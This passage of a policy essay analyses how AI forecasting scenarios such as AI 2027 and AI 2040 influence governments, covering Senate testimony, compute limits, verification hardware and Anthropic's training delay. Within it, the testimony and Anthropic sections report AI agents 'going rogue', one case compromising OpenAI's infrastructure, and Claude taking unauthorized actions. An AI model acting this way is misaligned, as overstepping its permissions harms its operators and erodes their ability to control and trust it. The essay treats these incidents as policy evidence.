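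The last question is whether adopting only part of the plan would still help. Greenblatt thinks Plan A would still work reasonably well if governments carried it out partially or badly, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves and a poor version could lead to a better one. That seems right for the inspection technology, which would be useful for almost any later agreement, but it is less clear for other parts. If governments made companies publish their training methods but didn't limit the speed of development, every company that was behind would get the leaders' methods in the middle of a race.

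## From scenario to policy

A government can adopt a measure from a plan it has never heard of, because other groups have proposed the same measure or an accident has made the need for it obvious. This makes it hard to tell what effects scenarios have had. There are four possible kinds, and each needs different evidence.

A scenario has received attention if influential people have read it or heard about it, and it is usually enough that they say so. It has changed vocabulary if people start describing the problem in its terms, which we can show by comparing what they said before and after. To show that someone adopted a proposal, we need to find the measure in a bill or a company's policy, along with some sign that the drafters got it from the scenario. Changed decisions are the hardest to establish, because we need evidence of what people would otherwise have done.

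### Who has read them

*AI 2027* drew an unusually large audience for a policy document. 80,000 Hours said in an earlier interview with Kokotajlo that about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and that video versions had millions of views. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

It is less clear what Vance took from the scenario, in which an AI race kills nearly everyone. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, so he evidently still worried about losing the race.

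*AI 2040* may reach some future officials through universities. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law in Texas, told Kokotajlo on Lawfare that he would assign *AI 2040* to his students and have them apply scenario scrutiny to their own ideas. Any effect on legislation would take years.

### Scenarios inside the British government

The UK Government Office for Science has a more direct route to policymakers. It wants departments to use its 2030 scenarios as a shared baseline, so that they don't each plan for a different future. A policy team is supposed to take a scenario, work out what it would mean for its own area, and test its draft policy against that. Teams can also use the scenarios to prepare for emergencies and choose early warning signs. The Office offers briefings, workshops and guidance to help them.

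In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. But neither the foreword nor the introduction names a policy that changed as a result, or a published policy that cites the scenarios. The document says that it is not a statement of policy.

The lack of citations doesn't prove much, because a team that drops a fragile proposal after a workshop has no reason to announce it. The Office could get better evidence with little effort by asking each team to record what it changed after the test.

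### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate for

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. His five-minute statement, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), made two requests.

He first asked for much more transparency. He said there had been several incidents of AI agents going rogue, and that in at least one the agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Yet the research group METR could investigate only one incident and had only six days on the premises.

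He also wanted the government to move compute away from automating AI research. For example, cutting research and development from about half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to 10 per cent would slow the race and leave more compute for customers and safety research.

The statement doesn't mention *AI 2040*, China or a treaty. Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI employee whose job had included forecasting, and his history there could explain the invitation just as well as his scenarios. When he left in 2024, he risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

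There is little evidence of how senators responded. One viewer of the two-hour hearing wrote that Hawley considered it critical to make AI companies' legal liability clear, while Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but insufficient. His team had reached the same conclusion in its essay on scenario scrutiny. Another viewer was surprised by how many politicians were "saying the thing". Neither viewer described a senator endorsing the limit on research compute.

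### Talk of pacing

AI companies' language changed noticeably in the summer of 2026. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that until recently the companies' stated plan was basically Plan D, an unrestrained race. The employees' open letter about pacing AI came out in July, and by his account OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. By September Anthropic was calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

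The timing is consistent with some influence from *AI 2040*, which had come out on 9 July. But the attack on Hugging Face also became news that month, and Anthropic made its statement in a post about incidents involving its own models. After those incidents, it paused some of its training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The incidents are enough to explain these decisions.

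Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done so. He proposed checking whether progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI slows. This is a sensible test because a company can easily adopt new vocabulary without slowing its research.

A policy proposal can also share a scenario's concern without being influenced by it. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress proposes a committee of both houses to address the danger of automated AI research. *AI 2027* is about the same danger, but the proposal's title and summary don't refer to any scenario. People have worried about machines that improve themselves since at least the 1960s, so the resemblance alone isn't evidence that the proposal draws on *AI 2027* or its successor.

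### Turning a treaty into small steps

*AI 2040* includes an "incremental AI policy wishlist" for 2027, two years before its treaty. A planner can draw up such a list by asking what the treaty would require on the day leaders agreed to it, which of those things take a long time to prepare, and which a single government could start alone.

Plan A begins with a pause in training. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that America and China could verify a pause today if every chip were switched off. To keep existing AI models running during the pause, the two countries would need retrofit kits that let a data centre serve customers but prevent large training runs.

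Kokotajlo's team estimates that developing and manufacturing the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Building monitoring into each new data centre might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to its cost. The small step for now is therefore a research grant. Even an announcement that the government might someday require such devices could persuade companies to start working on them.

The other items would also be useful before any treaty. Chip tracking could help intelligence agencies notice a secret project now, as well as help inspectors later. Whistleblower protection would make it safer for employees to report hidden dangers, as someone does in *AI 2027* just before the decisive vote.

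The limit on research compute is the most ambitious item. Kokotajlo has suggested 20 per cent as well as the 10 per cent he mentioned to the Senate, so the number is not settled. He thinks the idea is more feasible than people in Washington expect, partly because some researchers at AI companies are interested in it.

By early December 2026, these four items had reached very different stages:

| Item | Progress |
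|---|---|
| Limit on research compute | Proposed to a Senate subcommittee, but not federal law |
| Chip tracking | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 as the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where exported chips are |
| Whistleblower protection | Introduced in Congress in May 2025, and enacted for some AI company employees in California that September |
| Verification research | Partly funded, through small pilots and a government-backed team that tests monitoring devices |

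The bills on chips and whistleblowers are older than *AI 2040*, so it can't have inspired them. The wishlist mostly collects existing proposals and explains how they would fit into a larger plan. Other groups have similar lists. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to legislate for whistleblower protection and transparency about automated AI research. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models. This overlap probably helps the proposals, but it makes it harder to credit any one group.

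Congress has passed little AI legislation. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills on subjects ranging from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

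The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to constrain the pace of AI development, or pragmatic members of both parties could unite to speed up its adoption. A limit on research compute would almost certainly need the first coalition. Grants for verification devices might pass with either, since they don't slow AI development.

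Kokotajlo doesn't think the easier items would achieve much by themselves. He told Lawfare that the story's AI Transparency Act of 2027 matters but leaves the companies still racing, and that he may regret not including anything more important before the deal with China. Politicians might pass the easier items and then feel they have dealt with the problem.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Scenario groups can also use their models to judge decisions already made, such as the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay postpones pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, until at least January. Anthropic might wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier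 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project's model estimates when AI would reach a given level with and without a policy, and the difference between the two dates is the policy's effect. The model produces a wide range of possible delays because many of its inputs are very uncertain.

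The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying only one training run. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments with the help of existing models. They mainly lose the extra help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days (42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5). The 6 per cent is only an illustration, and the model behind the actual estimate is more complicated. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

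A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research, would do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping that wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei has proposed a legal minimum waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. By the same modelling, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period causes more delay than a single late training run because it applies again to each new model.

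The waiting period is also the closest thing so far to an adopted proposal. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested much the same idea, letting companies automate research only with older models. Lifland mentions that the team had written about it before but doesn't say that Amodei got it from them.

The estimates come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and they measure only speed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no specific incident had prompted the delay. If its engineers use the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let spies steal the model, the calculation won't include that benefit. But it does correct the assumption that a six-week delay makes dangerous AI arrive six weeks later.

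### Having a plan ready

Supporters of detailed plans say the plans will be useful if a disaster suddenly creates the political will to act. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending good policies "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen." On this view, Plan A doesn't need to be popular in 2026, as long as officials can find it when they need it.

Even some critics of Plan A accept this argument. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one agreed that people must have a plan ready in case the will to slow AI appears. But he thought Plan A wouldn't save anyone, because researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted legal penalties for sharing new methods, which is nearly the opposite of total research transparency.

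One of the plan's writers replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to the idea if there were political will for it and the drawbacks were manageable. Another reader asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using an efficient algorithm that only they knew about.

Officials would have little time for this debate in a crisis, and they might choose a plan simply because it was the most detailed. That is a good reason to work out several plans in detail beforehand, including the politically easier versions that Larsen has asked other researchers to look for.

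### Whether stories of a race encourage one

Richard Ngo worries that planning for a race could help cause one. For example, an American official might read a scenario in which China steals American models and races to superintelligence, and therefore support faster development and more secrecy. Chinese officials might notice and speed up their own work. Each government would then take the other's reaction as proof that the scenario was right, although neither may have wanted a race.

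Something similar has happened before. Scientists urged America to build an atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on a large bomb programme by 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the Manhattan Project carried on.

A warning can also prevent what it describes, as *AI 2027* was meant to do. The scenario can't have started the race, since America imposed its sweeping chip export controls two and a half years before it was published. At most it made an existing rivalry worse. Vance's answer about China is the kind of reaction critics fear, but he might well have said the same without reading *AI 2027*.

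Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could give some officials the race ending of *AI 2027*, others the treaty story from *AI 2040*, and a third group neither, then ask everyone whether they would support joint inspections with China. If stories of a race make officials more hostile to a deal, stories of a deal might make them more open to one, which would be a reason to write more scenarios like *AI 2040*.

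Critics also fear that vivid dates distract people from a scenario's substance. The newsletter jasmi.news is more favourable, arguing that the world has plenty of policy reports and needs new styles that shock people into considering more possibilities. It also credits the *AI 2027* team with courage for making predictions that events can so clearly disprove, and expects people to mock the team for its mistakes.

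The mockery could do real damage if it spreads to recommendations that don't depend on the dates. Whistleblower protection would be just as useful if superintelligence arrived in 2035, but an opponent could still dismiss it in 2028 as an idea from *AI 2027*. In the Senate, Kokotajlo didn't present a scenario, but said there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He then asked for two measures that would still make sense if it took longer.
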